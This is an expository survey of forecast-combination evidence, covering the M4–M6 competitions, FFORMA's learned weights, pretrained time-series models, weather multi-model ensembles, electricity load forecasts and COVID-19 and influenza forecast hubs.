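Economic records are short, and the researcher who proposes a method usually also chooses the data, the benchmark and which version of the method to report. Forecasting competitions reduce both problems by scoring many people's forecasts of many series against outcomes the entrants could not see. The best known are the M competitions, which Spyros Makridakis has organised since 1982.

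### How a competition works

The organisers publish the history of each series, keep the latest values secret, and announce the scoring rule and benchmarks in advance. Every team forecasts the same dates, and nobody can change an entry once scoring begins. An entrant therefore can't tune a method to the test outcomes, switch to a more favourable error measure, or drop the series on which the method failed. With thousands of series, one unusual month is also much less likely to determine the ranking the way July did for the airline forecasts of 1953.

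| | M4 (2018) | M5 (2020) | M6 (2022–23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 100,000, mostly economic and business data | 42,840 series of Walmart sales, from single products to the whole dataset | 100 shares and exchange-traded funds |
| Task | Next 6 to 48 periods | Next 28 days | Probabilities for each asset's relative return over four weeks, 12 times |
| Score | Percentage errors and scaled absolute errors | Scaled squared errors, weighted by dollar sales | Squared errors of cumulative probabilities |
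| Benchmark | Simple average of three exponential smoothing methods | Exponential smoothing | Equal probabilities |

A competition can hide the outcomes but still reveal how well forecasts score against them. *M5 accuracy competition* (2021) describes a first phase in which teams could submit up to five entries a day for a 28-day validation period and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The organisers then released those outcomes, and the teams forecast the next 28 days without feedback. Each team could enter only one final set of forecasts. The M6 organisers had no outcomes to hide because teams forecast events that had not happened yet.

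The score also determines which theorems apply. Under convex scores, such as those of M5 and M6, an average of forecasts is guaranteed to do no worse than its components do on average. This guarantee does not hold for half of the M4 score, the symmetric percentage error (sMAPE), which divides the absolute error by the average of the forecast and the outcome. If demand is 100 and two forecasts are 100 and 300, their errors are 0% and 100%, which average 50%, but the combined forecast of 200 has an error of 67%.

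### M4: combinations at the top

In *The M4 Competition* (2018), the organisers report that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical models. None of the six pure machine-learning entries beat the benchmark combination. *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods* (Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis, 2020) gives each leading entry's improvement on that benchmark. The figures below use the official score, which averages a method's sMAPE and mean absolute scaled error (MASE), each relative to a seasonally adjusted no-change forecast.

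| Place | Method | Improvement on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exponential smoothing merged with a neural network | 8.6% |
| 2 | FFORMA, with weights learned across series | 6.7% |
| 3 | Statistical models, with weights from rolling backtests | 6.3% |
| 6 | Median of four models | 5.6% |

FFORMA, which used learned weights, had an error only about 1.2% lower than the median combination's. The two entries also combined different models, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. *Weighted Ensemble of Statistical Models* (2018), by the third-placed team, reports that choosing which models to combine was the team's hardest and most important task, and that adding even weak models sometimes helped.

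Twelve of the 17 most accurate methods in the M4 competition were combinations, but this is weaker evidence for combining than it looks, because entrants chose their own methods. M4 compared 61 methods, including its benchmarks. If 43 of them had been combinations, a random 17 would have included about 12. Better forecasters may also have preferred to combine.

The ranking of the top entries depends on how the organisers average over series. Monthly and yearly series make up 71% of M4, while only 414 series are hourly. *M4 forecasting competition*, a re-analysis of the published scores, gave each of the six data frequencies equal influence. This moved the third-placed entry to first and the official winner to third, while FFORMA stayed second. The result still favours the two entries with estimated weights, but this averaging gives the 414 hourly series as much influence as the 48,000 monthly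 ones.

A ranking does not show whether the component forecasts met a theorem's conditions. M4 also excluded series with missing values or many zeros, so it could not test some of the most common violations. Researchers can learn more from the forecasts themselves. Agathangelou and his coauthors re-ran the ten best methods and examined the series with the largest average errors. On most of the daily, monthly, quarterly and yearly examples, all ten methods made almost identical errors, so no weights that sum to one could have reduced the errors much. *About the theory of simple average forecast combinations* (2020) tests theory more directly than a ranking does, by deriving conditions under which the simple average beats the individual forecasts and checking them on M4 data.

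### The median of four models

Petropoulos and Svetunkov (2020), in *A Simple Combination of Univariate Models*, describe the simple scheme that came sixth. They fit four models to each series separately:

- exponential smoothing;
- complex exponential smoothing, a relative that allows non-linear trends;
- ARIMA, an extension of the autoregressive model;
- a version of the Theta method, which had won the previous competition, M3, and handles long-term trends and short-term movements separately.

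The combined forecast for each future period is the median of the four models' forecasts, which is the average of the middle two. With forecasts of 100, 104, 110 and 160, the median is 107 and the mean is 118.5. The method has no weights to estimate, and a model's influence depends on where its forecast falls among the others, not on its past accuracy. Exponential smoothing was one of the middle two in 56% to 65% of cases, depending on the data frequency, and complex exponential smoothing in 28% to 50%.

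The table shows how much higher each alternative's error was than the median's.

| Alternative | sMAPE, all series | MASE, all series | sMAPE, hourly series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 7.1% | 7.7% | 10.5% |
| Complex exponential smoothing | 8.5% | 9.6% | 124.2% |
| ARIMA | 6.7% | 6.5% | 4.3% |
| Theta method | 2.6% | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| Mean of the four | 0.3% | 0.0% | 16.0% |

The median beat the best single model by about 3%, but over all series it was hardly different from the mean. Its advantage over the mean was clearest on the hourly data, where complex exponential smoothing did badly and made the mean less accurate. The Theta method alone was as good as the median on yearly data but 15% worse on weekly data, so a forecaster using one model at a time would have needed to know when to switch.

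Shaub (2020), in *Fast and accurate yearly time series forecasting with forecast combinations*, reports a similar result for a very simple combination that came third on the yearly series. Its accuracy came from avoiding poor forecasts rather than from beating the best individual models.

### How FFORMA learns its weights

Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *FFORMA*, use thousands of other series to decide how to weight the forecasts of a new one. The name stands for feature-based forecast model averaging. *An Accurate and Fully-Automated Ensemble Model for Weekly Time Series Forecasting* (2020), which adapts the method to weekly data, sets out the procedure:

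1. Hold back the last part of every training series as a validation period.
2. Calculate 42 features of the remaining part, such as the strength of its trend, its seasonality and its serial correlation.
3. Fit every model in the pool to that part, forecast the validation period and record each model's loss.
4. Train gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees that each correct the ones before, to turn a series' features into a set of positive weights that sum to one.
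5. For a series to be forecast, calculate the features from its full history, get weights from the trees, and average the models' forecasts.

Let Fₙ be the features of series n and Lₙᵢ the loss of model i on its validation period. *Forecasting large collections of time series* (2023) describes the training problem in these terms. The trees choose the weight function w to minimise

Σₙ Σᵢ wᵢ(Fₙ) × Lₙᵢ.

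FFORMA's training objective is the weighted average of the models' losses, not the loss of their weighted average forecast, so it does not account for errors that cancel. Suppose two models have average losses of 10 and 11 on a certain kind of series, and the simple average of their forecasts has a loss of 6. The objective is still lowest when the first model gets all the weight. Training the trees in small steps usually keeps the weights from becoming so extreme. FFORMA therefore learns which models suit which series, and most of the gain from diversity is a by-product. A later version uses the diversity of the forecasts in place of the series' features.

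### Why thousands of series make weights cheaper

By Elliott and Liao's formula, estimating weights for eight models from 30 past periods of one series adds about 23% to the optimal MSE, far more than most pools could gain. If 1,000 series had the same optimal weights and unrelated errors, they would provide 30,000 periods, and the increase would fall to about 0.02%. If their errors instead had a correlation of 0.05, they would provide only as much information as about 20 unrelated series, and the increase would be about 1.2%, which a modest gain could still exceed.

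Sharing weights across series adds error of its own when the optimal weights differ between series. Suppose model A has an error variance of 16 on half of the series and 64 on the rest, model B has the reverse, and their errors are uncorrelated. The optimal weights on A and B are 0.8 and 0.2 for the first half and 0.2 and 0.8 for the second, which gives an MSE of 12.8. The best weights shared by all the series are equal weights, with an MSE of 20. Pooling the series to estimate one set of weights therefore can't improve on the simple average in this example, however many series there are.

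Features can recover the gain if they show which model suits a series. Applying the wrong set of weights gives an MSE of 41.6, so the learner must identify the type correctly more than 75% of the time to beat the simple average, unless it uses less extreme weights. *Flexible global forecast combinations* (2022) proposes a compromise that fits the weights for related series together but uses the data to determine how similar they should be. The method adapted well to groups of 16 to 70 economic and financial series from M4, whichever weighting scheme it used.

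The approach fails when the training series poorly represent the new ones. *FFORMPP* (2019), a related method, stresses that the training collection needs diverse features. FFORMA's features suit some data better than others. *FRANS* (2022) points out that their design drew on series from M3 and M4, and that some of them can't be calculated for short series. The shortest yearly series in M4 have 13 observations, and holding back six for validation leaves seven. A shock that hits all the series at once also undermines the learned weights, because every series then biases them in the same direction.

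### M5: large gains and many losses

The M5 competition used daily sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores from 2011 to 2016. The winning entry trained several LightGBM models (an efficient form of gradient-boosted trees) on groups of related series and averaged their forecasts with equal weights. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021) reports that the winner's error was 22.4% lower than that of exponential smoothing, the best benchmark. The top three entries all used simple averages.

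The winner's margin over the benchmark comes partly from its models, which learned from all the products together and could use prices, holidays and promotions, so it doesn't measure the gain from combining. The benchmark was a single method, so the official results also don't show how the winner compares with its own best component.

They provide no direct test of learned weights against equal ones either. Su and colleagues later applied their shrinkage method to pools of 10 and 15 forecasts of the M5 series. It was more accurate than every method they compared it with, at every level of aggregation. This suggests learned weights can improve accuracy even in a pool of strong forecasts, but the M5 outcomes were already public, so the result lacks the safeguard of forecasts submitted before the outcomes were known.

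Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, shows that entries with excellent overall scores often failed to beat exponential smoothing on individual series. The winner had a lower MSE than exponential smoothing on only 58.5% of the series. The second-place entry did so on just 6.7%, largely because it forecast whole numbers. On 19.3% of the series, exponential smoothing beat all five leading entries. The organisers weighted series by their dollar sales, so a retailer that cares about its slowest-selling products could reasonably choose a different method.

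Only 7.5% of the 5,507 teams beat exponential smoothing. Kolassa acknowledges that some of the teams that didn't may have lost interest after a first attempt. Kolassa also warns that a leaderboard rewards erratic forecasts, since a team loses nothing by finishing 50th instead of 20th but gains a lot from a lucky place in the top ten. With so many entrants, part of the winner's margin is probably luck.

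The M5 competition's 30,490 product-store series provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they all cover the same 28 days in the same stores. If one method's advantage over another had a correlation of only 0.01 between any two series, the full set would provide about as much evidence as 100 independent series. Walmart is not a typical retailer either, because it keeps prices low all year and runs few promotions, which makes its sales easier to forecast with exponential smoothing. *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* (2021) also questions whether the results apply to retailers in other countries.

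A test from October 2026 shows how much the choice of days can matter. *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (2026) compares LightGBM with a world model (a type of neural network) and with the average of the two. Lower scores are better.

| M5 test period | LightGBM | World model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 84 days, store level and above | 0.634 | 0.660 | 0.591 |
| Last 84 days, item levels | 0.886 | 0.859 | 0.856 |
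| The competition's 28 days | 0.551 | 0.643 | 0.565 |

The average did best over 84 days, but LightGBM alone did best over the official 28 days. On six of eight retail datasets, the average was clearly more accurate than LightGBM more often than it was clearly less accurate. The paper did not use the final weeks for tuning, but it states that they were not unseen, because an earlier version had already scored other models on part of them.

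### M6: live forecasts of financial markets

Teams in M6 forecast outcomes that had not yet happened. Every four weeks from March 2022, they gave the probability that each of 100 assets would finish in the best-performing fifth, the next fifth, and so on. The benchmark, which gave every fifth a probability of 20%, scored 0.160, where lower is better. Over the year, only 38 of the 163 teams that had entered from the start beat it, none by more than about 2.5%.

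The teams' mean score was about 0.179, clearly worse than the benchmark's, but the simple average of all 138 sets of forecasts that differed from the benchmark scored better than the benchmark. Krogh and Vedelsby's identity partly explains this, because the score is a squared error and the many overconfident teams made the forecasts vary widely. The identity does not guarantee that averaging will improve the score enough to beat the benchmark.

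The averaged forecasts of the most accurate 5% to 15% of teams were more accurate than those of the best individual team. Nobody could have computed that average in time, because choosing the teams requires the final ranking. The average of all the teams is the fairer test because it doesn't depend on that ranking.

The organisers' analysis doesn't compare equal weights with learned weights or count how many of the leading entries were combinations. Only 28% of teams submitted new forecasts in the last round, and the organisers reused the other teams' earlier forecasts. Twelve rounds in a single year also provide little evidence about other market conditions.

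### Combining pretrained models

Newer benchmarks include pretrained or "foundation" models. These are neural networks that learn from huge collections of time series and can then forecast an unfamiliar series without fitting. One widely used benchmark, GIFT-Eval, has 24 datasets and more than 144,000 series. *TimeCopilot* (2025) combined three such models, Chronos-2, TimesFM and TiRex, for about $24 in computing costs. The combination performed best overall among the GIFT-Eval entries that other researchers could reproduce.

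GIFT-Eval is public, so its entrants can see the test data in advance, which M4's entrants could not. *Modèles de Fondation et Ajustement* (2025), a French study, notes that the training data of two pretrained models, Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM-2.0, included a limited part of the benchmark's data. TimeCopilot's combination uses models from the same two families, so their training data needs to be checked for the same overlap. Combining forecasts doesn't remove the problem, because estimated weights would favour a model that had been trained on the benchmark's data.

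Two papers from 2026 use learned rules. *Toto 2.0* applies FFORMA's approach to pretrained models, with separate weights for each stretch of data to be forecast. It also fine-tunes a single model on a mixture of data, 15% of which comes from the benchmark's official training portion and 45% from a companion collection whose makers tried to exclude the test datasets. It does not use either result to support its claims about forecasting without fine-tuning. *TW3Cast* picks among lightly fine-tuned models with a fixed rule chosen entirely on the training portion. The test outcomes therefore don't affect the choice of rule, but the rule is still learned from earlier stretches of the same datasets, so a good score wouldn't show that it works on unfamiliar ones.

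The possible gain from switching between models depends on how often the best one changes. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) divides the series into eight types and reports errors relative to a seasonal no-change forecast. At short horizons, TimesFM 3.0 averages about 0.626 across the types, against 0.636 for Toto 2.0 and 0.644 for Chronos-2. Using the best model for each type would lower the average error by only 0.2%. At medium horizons, switching could help more on some types. On one, Chronos-2 has an error of 0.608 and TimesFM 3.0 has 0.710. Averaging the forecasts could help more than switching if the models' errors partly cancel, but that can't be determined from each model's separate scores.

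Older forecast combinations remain competitive. *Foundation or Formula?* (October 2026) scored TimesFM-3 and other pretrained models on M4's monthly series with long histories, alongside the ten best M4 entries of 2018. A combination of exponential smoothing, ARIMA and the Theta method had an error 13% below that of the seasonally adjusted no-change forecast. Its average rank was statistically indistinguishable from that of the best of the 22 methods, and the same was true of six M4 entries and three pretrained models. M4's outcomes have been public since 2018, so the pretrained models may have been trained on some of them. The three classical models could not have been, because each is fitted only to the history of the series it forecasts.

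## Evidence from weather, electricity and epidemic forecasting

Competitions usually score each method on a few weeks or months of outcomes, while weather services, grid operators and public health agencies have to forecast every day or week for years, using the data available at the time. Researchers in these fields have described when they expect combining forecasts to help. In weather forecasting, the main condition is that the component models are overconfident. In electricity and epidemic forecasting, the main condition is that a component's past accuracy predicts its future accuracy.

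### How a pool can beat its best weather model

A weather centre runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions. It treats the spread of this set of runs, called an ensemble, as a probability forecast. A multi-model ensemble combines the runs of several models, which makes it a linear pool. An ensemble is overconfident if its runs lie close together around the wrong value.

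Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller (2008), in *Can multi‐model combination really enhance the prediction skill of probabilistic ensemble forecasts?*, asked how a pool that includes weaker models can beat the best single model. They wrote a program that generates artificial forecasts with a chosen level of skill and overconfidence for each model. Their score, which they had described in a 2006 conference abstract, removes the advantage a pool gets from having more runs. The pool beat the best model only when the models were overconfident, and then even adding a poor model could help. They found the same pattern in real seasonal temperature forecasts from DEMETER, a European project that combined several models.

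Weigel (2011), in *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales*, explains the mechanism with a later version of the artificial forecasts:

outcome = signal + chance

one run of a model = signal + model error + variation between runs

The signal is whatever a good model could predict, such as the effect of a warm Pacific on next season's temperatures. A model's error is the same in all its runs, so it shifts that model's whole ensemble. If different models have independent errors, pooling their runs widens the spread, and the errors partly cancel in the average.

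Suppose the signal and the chance component each have a variance of 1, each model's error has a variance of 0.5, and each model's runs vary around their own mean with a variance of 0.5. For large ensembles, the table compares the MSE of the forecast's mean with the forecast's variance, and the two should match.

| Forecast | MSE of the mean | Variance of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.50 | 0.50 |
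| Two models, independent errors | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Five models, independent errors | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Ten models, independent errors | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Five models, error correlation 0.6 | 1.34 | 0.66 |
| One model, recalibrated | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Five models, error correlation 0.6, recalibrated after pooling | 1.25 | 1.25 |

With independent errors, each added model brings the two columns closer together. With correlated errors, the pool remains overconfident however many models it contains.

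The "only if" in the 2008 result depends on how the artificial forecasts are generated. In Weigel's 2011 version, a model without model error captures the whole signal, so all such models give the same forecast and pooling them adds nothing. Real models may each capture a different part of the signal. Weigel and Bowler (2009), in *Comment on ‘Can multi‐model combination really enhance the prediction skill’*, tried two improved versions of the generator, and combining reliable forecasts could improve on the components in only one of them. They argued that this version may suit forecasts for the coming days, while the other may be more appropriate for seasonal forecasts. Gneiting and Ranjan's simulated pool of calibrated forecasters, which beat each of its components, is also a counterexample to a general "only if".

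The claim that a poor model can help needs a similar limit. Weigel says it holds if the model is poor because it is overconfident, but not if it lacks the signal. Adding a seasonal model that cannot represent El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, would worsen a pool of models that can.

### Recalibrating one model instead

If pooling works by widening forecasts that are too narrow, a forecaster might get the same benefit more easily by widening one model's forecasts. *Seasonal Ensemble Forecasts* (Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller, 2009) compares the two approaches. Its recalibration method uses past forecasts to move the ensemble mean towards the long-run average and rescale the spread. In the table above, recalibration gives one model the right spread and reduces its MSE from 1.50 to 1.33, which is slightly better than pooling five models with correlated errors but much worse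 than pooling five with independent errors.

In principle, pooling is better than recalibration, because recalibration moves the mean towards the long-run average and so discards part of the signal. With three DEMETER models and real temperature and precipitation forecasts, however, recalibrated single models could do about as well on average, depending on the score, especially where little was predictable. Weigel and his coauthors concluded that neither method is generally better, and that the best forecasts seem to come from pooling first and recalibrating afterwards. Pooling models that had already been recalibrated had little effect, which fits the 2008 result, because recalibration removes the overconfidence that pooling would have reduced.

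Hagedorn, Buizza and colleagues (2012), in *Comparing TIGGE multimodel forecasts with reforecast-calibrated ECMWF ensemble forecasts*, made a similar comparison for forecasts up to 15 days ahead, mainly for the winter of 2008–09. They pooled the operational ensembles of nine weather centres. The pool of all nine was no better than the best single ensemble, which came from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A pool of the best four was better than ECMWF's ensemble alone, but after recalibration ECMWF's ensemble was at least as good as that pool.

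The nine-model pool weighted every run equally, so ECMWF's 51 runs had 21% of the weight, compared with 44% in the four-model pool. Part of the improvement may therefore come from giving the best model more weight. Pools without ECMWF could not beat ECMWF alone. The comparison with recalibration also favours ECMWF, the only centre that had re-run its current model on dates from the previous 18 years. Hagedorn and colleagues could recalibrate that model using 90 past forecasts for each date, but they corrected the other models only for their average error over the last 30 days.

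Here too, estimating weights that beat equal weights takes long records. Weigel reports that equal weights on two seasonal forecasting systems gave a much better forecast than either system alone, and that weights estimated from 40 years of past forecasts did better still. Weights estimated from fewer than 20 years did worse than equal weights. For climate projections several decades ahead, there are hardly any outcomes to estimate weights from.

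### Weights that follow the state of the atmosphere

Wang and colleagues built TaiJi, a system that combines five forecasts using weights that change with the weather. Three of the forecasts come from machine-learning models (Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FuXi) and two from ECMWF (a single high-resolution run and the mean of its ensemble). A small neural network takes these forecasts and the state of the atmosphere over the last 12 hours as input. For every point on a global grid and every lead time, it produces five weights and a correction to add to the weighted forecast. They trained TaiJi on forecasts from 2018, tuned it on 2019 and tested it on 2020.

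In the 2020 test, TaiJi had a lower RMSE than all five of its components for eight weather variables at nearly every lead time from 12 hours to 10 days. Under the no-harm argument, combining should give a strict gain when the best component changes with circumstances, as it did here. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather led at short lead times, FuXi in the middle range, and ECMWF's ensemble mean at the longest. TaiJi's weights followed this pattern. GraphCast's weight averaged more than 50% at short range, and the ensemble mean had the largest weight at day 10.

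A fixed set of weights for each lead time could exploit the same pattern without using the state of the atmosphere. The test on global fields includes neither fixed weights of this kind nor a simple average, so it does not measure how much the changing weights contribute. Wang and colleagues did test other parts of the design.

| Version of TaiJi | RMSE, temperature near the ground (K) | RMSE, geopotential at 500 hPa (m²/s²) |
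|---|---|---|
| Main version | 1.20 | 279.9 |
| Weights restricted to between 0 and 1 | 1.26 | 293.3 |
| No added correction | 1.29 | 297.8 |
| Each forecast corrected before weighting | 1.18 | 278.4 |

Leaving out the correction worsened the forecasts more than restricting the weights did. Correcting each forecast before weighting it gave slightly lower errors than the main version. The paper states that this order reduced a second measure of skill, the correlation between forecast and observed departures from normal, but its figures show a slight increase.

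For tropical cyclones, Wang and colleagues compared a version of TaiJi with the standard benchmark, the simple average of the five predicted tracks. TaiJi's position error was about 10% lower at 36 hours ahead, 8.3% lower at 48 hours and 6.7% lower at 96 hours. In the third of cases where the components disagreed most, its error at 36 hours was 17% lower. Weighting can improve more on a simple average when the components differ, but the advantage in those cases faded beyond 60 hours, when the initial state no longer indicated which model would be most accurate.

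Part of the cyclone gain came from removing an error that all the components shared. All five moved storms too slowly. At 48 hours ahead, the simple average lagged by 42 km and TaiJi by 21 km. As Typhoon Bavi approached land, every component's forecast track passed west of the actual landfall point. The simple average missed by 51 km and TaiJi by 37 km.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the no-harm argument does not guarantee that a trained system will do no harm, so the case for TaiJi rests on the 2020 test. That test covers one year and a few hundred storm-centred forecasts. It scores every forecast against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. This makes ECMWF's forecasts look worse at the shortest lead times, because they start from a different estimate of the atmosphere. TaiJi also uses ERA5 for current conditions, and a live service would have to replace ERA5 with an estimate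 available at forecast time.

### Electricity load with late and revised outcomes

Kim and colleagues asked whether an outsider could improve the load forecasts that European grid operators publish without risking a much worse result. Their exponential-weights rule combined each published forecast with two corrected versions, one using a correction learned once from old data and the other using a correction that kept being updated.

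The published forecast is itself a component, so the regret bound limits how far the combination's accumulated loss can exceed that of the published forecast. This protection has several conditions:

- The losses must stay within a known range. Kim and colleagues could not know the largest error in advance.
- The learning rate must suit the length of the record. They used the same rate everywhere.
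- The standard bound assumes that each loss is known before the next forecast. With a fixed delay, a similar bound holds, but it grows as if the record were longer by a factor of roughly the delay. For daily forecasts and a delay of 30 days, that makes it about five times looser.
- The rule must learn from the same outcomes that later determine its score.

Load figures do not meet the last condition, because provisional figures appear within an hour and settled figures appear up to three months later. The table gives the change in MSE relative to the published forecast, so negative numbers are improvements. The revision is the average difference between the provisional and settled figures.

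| Zone | Revision | Learned from and scored on provisional figures | Learned from provisional, scored on settled | Learned from settled figures 30 days late, scored on settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 0.6% | −57.3% | −53.2% | −46.9% |
| Portugal | 2.2% | −2.4% | −0.1% | −9.2% |
| Croatia | 2.6% | −0.3% | −0.6% | −15.7% |
| Belgium | 3.2% | −0.1% | +0.2% | −6.5% |
| Denmark | 3.9% | −0.5% | +0.4% | −11.2% |
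| Germany | 5.9% | −25.0% | −25.0% | −43.7% |
| Italy | 9.4% | −10.1% | +6.2% | −50.3% |

The first column of results has gains in all seven zones, but those in Croatia, Belgium and Denmark are tiny, and there the rule mainly avoided harm. In Denmark, the continually learning correction alone would have raised the MSE by 85%, while the rule kept 64% of its weight on the published forecast. In Hungary, the rule gave the published forecast no weight. A simple average of the three components improved only four of the seven zones, because it gives a correction a third of the weight even when that correction is bad. In this pool, where one component is sometimes terrible, learned weights clearly beat equal ones.

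Four gains remained when forecasts were scored on settled figures, but those in Portugal and Croatia were smaller than the variation between training runs, which leaves two clear successes. Under the same scoring, a 10% gain in Italy became a 6% loss. Learning from settled figures worked with a delay of 30 days, but Kim and colleagues could not test a delay of 90 days because choosing the method's starting weights would have taken 291 of the 297 days set aside for preparation.

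A simpler remedy is to multiply the published forecast by the past ratio of settled to provisional load at each hour of the day. In Italy, this lowered the MSE by 82%, more than the combination did. In Hungary it raised the MSE by 33%, and in Denmark by 66% because the ratio had drifted by about three percentage points.

The starting weights matter because the rule cannot adjust them until the first outcomes arrive. Kim and colleagues tried a fourth component, which added the average of recent errors to the published forecast. On its own, it lowered the MSE by an average of 18.1% on provisional figures, compared with 13.7% for the three-part combination, but it made Denmark's forecasts 23% worse. Including it in the combination raised the average reduction to 20.9% but made Denmark's forecasts 5% worse. The rule had given the new component 60% of the initial weight in Denmark, based on a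 short preparation period. A bound on accumulated loss does not rule out an early setback like this.

### How forecast hubs work

A forecast hub collects epidemic forecasts from many teams, in a common format, before anyone knows the outcomes. Each week, the teams submit quantiles for every region and week ahead. The hub checks the files, combines the valid ones, and later scores all the forecasts against the reported figures.

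The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began in April 2020 with forecasts of weekly deaths up to four weeks ahead, and added cases in July. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) based its official forecasts on the hub's combined forecasts. A European hub started in 2021 and received forecasts from 48 models for 32 countries in its first 52 weeks, according to *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*. The CDC runs a similar project for influenza, called FluSight. In the 2024–25 season, FluSight asked for 23 quantiles of hospital admissions in 53 regions, according to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*.

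Hubs usually score forecasts with the weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS for forecasts made up of quantiles. Lower scores are better. Because the score is in units of cases, deaths or admissions, a team that submits only in quiet weeks looks good. *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, a study of combined COVID-19 forecasts, explains the usual solution, which is to compare each pair of forecasters only on the dates they share and then average the ratios of their scores.

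Hubs usually combine forecasts one quantile at a time. The US hub at first took the mean at each quantile and switched to the median in July 2020. Teams sometimes submitted extreme forecasts because of software errors, wrong assumptions or faulty data. In February 2021, for example, Ohio reported a large spike in deaths, which the authorities spread over earlier dates within a week. Some forecasts made in between were far too high. The mean and the median scored about the same in most weeks, but the mean occasionally failed badly. The European hub switched to the median in July 2021.

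### Trained weights for COVID-19 forecasts

Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, tested whether the US hub should give better teams more weight. Their trained method took the ten best forecasters of the previous 12 weeks and set

weight ∝ e^(−θ × relative score),

where a forecaster's relative score is 1 if it did as well as a simple no-change forecast and lower if it did better. The method re-estimated the single number θ each week, choosing the value that would have given the combination the best score over the 12 weeks. With θ at 0, the weights are equal. With θ at 5, three forecasters with relative scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 would get weights of 67%, 24% and 9%.

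Ray and colleagues developed their methods on forecasts made up to April 2021, where trained weights performed better than equal weights for both cases and deaths. They then fixed the methods and tested them on new forecasts from 3 May 2021 to 14 March 2022. Trained weights were still better for deaths but were worse for cases.

For deaths, a few teams were consistently good. The trained combination gave them more weight and beat the equally weighted median in nearly every week. For cases, the trained combination relied on one team until that team stopped submitting in June 2021, then shifted weight to another. In July, the second team was the only one to predict the rapid growth of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. The team kept predicting growth as the wave ended, and within weeks it had the worst score. By then, the trained combination had increased that team's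 weight. The same thing happened with a different team in the Omicron wave of January 2022.

Ray and colleagues also calculated the weights that would have been best each week. One week's best weights were only weakly related to the next week's, so even a much longer record might not have helped. They think the results for cases and deaths differed mainly because deaths follow cases. Reported cases give early warning of a change in deaths, but nothing gives a comparably reliable warning of a change in cases. The best recent forecasters of cases were therefore often those who extended the current trend, which fails at a peak.

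The hub adopted trained weights for deaths in November 2021. In January 2022 it also limited any one team's weight, after tests on past forecasts. Ray and colleagues warn that those tests were not a prospective evaluation, unlike the comparison that began in May 2021.

### Three influenza seasons

In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) applied the same weighting formula to FluSight's forecasts of hospital admissions. They trained the weights on the previous two, four or six weeks, capped each team's weight at 30%, and combined the quantiles by weighted mean or weighted median. The table gives each method's score relative to FluSight's official combination, the equally weighted median, so figures below 1 are improvements. The last row gives the share of outcomes that fell inside the official combination's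 95% intervals.

| Method | National 2022–23 | National 2023–24 | National 2024–25 | States 2022–23 | States 2023–24 | States 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
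| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.04 |
| Coverage of official 95% intervals | 81% | 91% | 92% | 81% | 92% | 91% |

Trained methods beat the official combination in 23 of the 36 comparisons, and each of the six columns had at least one that did. But no single method was better in all six, and a forecaster has to choose one before the season starts. Adopting the previous season's winner each year would have produced national forecasts 11% and then 8% worse than the official combination, and state forecasts 3% better and then 4% worse.

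The trained means did much worse than the official combination on the national forecasts of 2022–23. Their scores were 2.3 to 3.6 times as high, while the absolute errors of their central forecasts were only about 1.4 times as high. This suggests that extreme outer quantiles from one or more teams caused most of the difference in scores.

Frutos and colleagues suggest that short training periods may suit volatile seasons such as 2024–25, which had several peaks, and long ones may suit steadier seasons. The national results for the last two seasons fit this idea, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and three seasons are too few to test it. They also found that component weights changed a lot during each season, much as the weights had for COVID-19 cases. They conclude that the equally weighted median may remain the better choice until a trained method consistently outperforms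 it.

A combination can beat other combinations without being the best forecast available. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* ranks FluSight's official combination 8th of 32 forecasts by total score in 2023–24 and 20th of 42 in 2024–25. The ranking adds up scores measured in numbers of admissions, so the largest outbreaks dominate it. Even so, 20th of 42 is a poor result for a combination of the competing forecasts, and it shows that the median of many teams' forecasts will not always rank near the top.

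### Probabilities or quantiles for epidemics

All of these hub combinations work quantile by quantile. The alternative, the linear pool, usually gives wider forecasts. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, treat the choice between the two in epidemiology as dependent on context. According to *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, the linear pool keeps the variation between models as part of the uncertainty, while quantile averaging treats it as sampling error and cancels it.

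Suppose two models forecast 100 and 300 hospital admissions because one assumes that a new variant evades immunity and the other assumes that it doesn't. Nobody yet knows which assumption is right, so the combined forecast should keep the disagreement. If the models make the same assumption and differ only because each was fitted to noisy data, it makes more sense to cancel the difference. Epidemiologists often have to make this choice without evidence from past scores. They also make projections for scenarios that may never occur, such as a vaccination campaign, and a projection can't be scored if its scenario doesn't occur.

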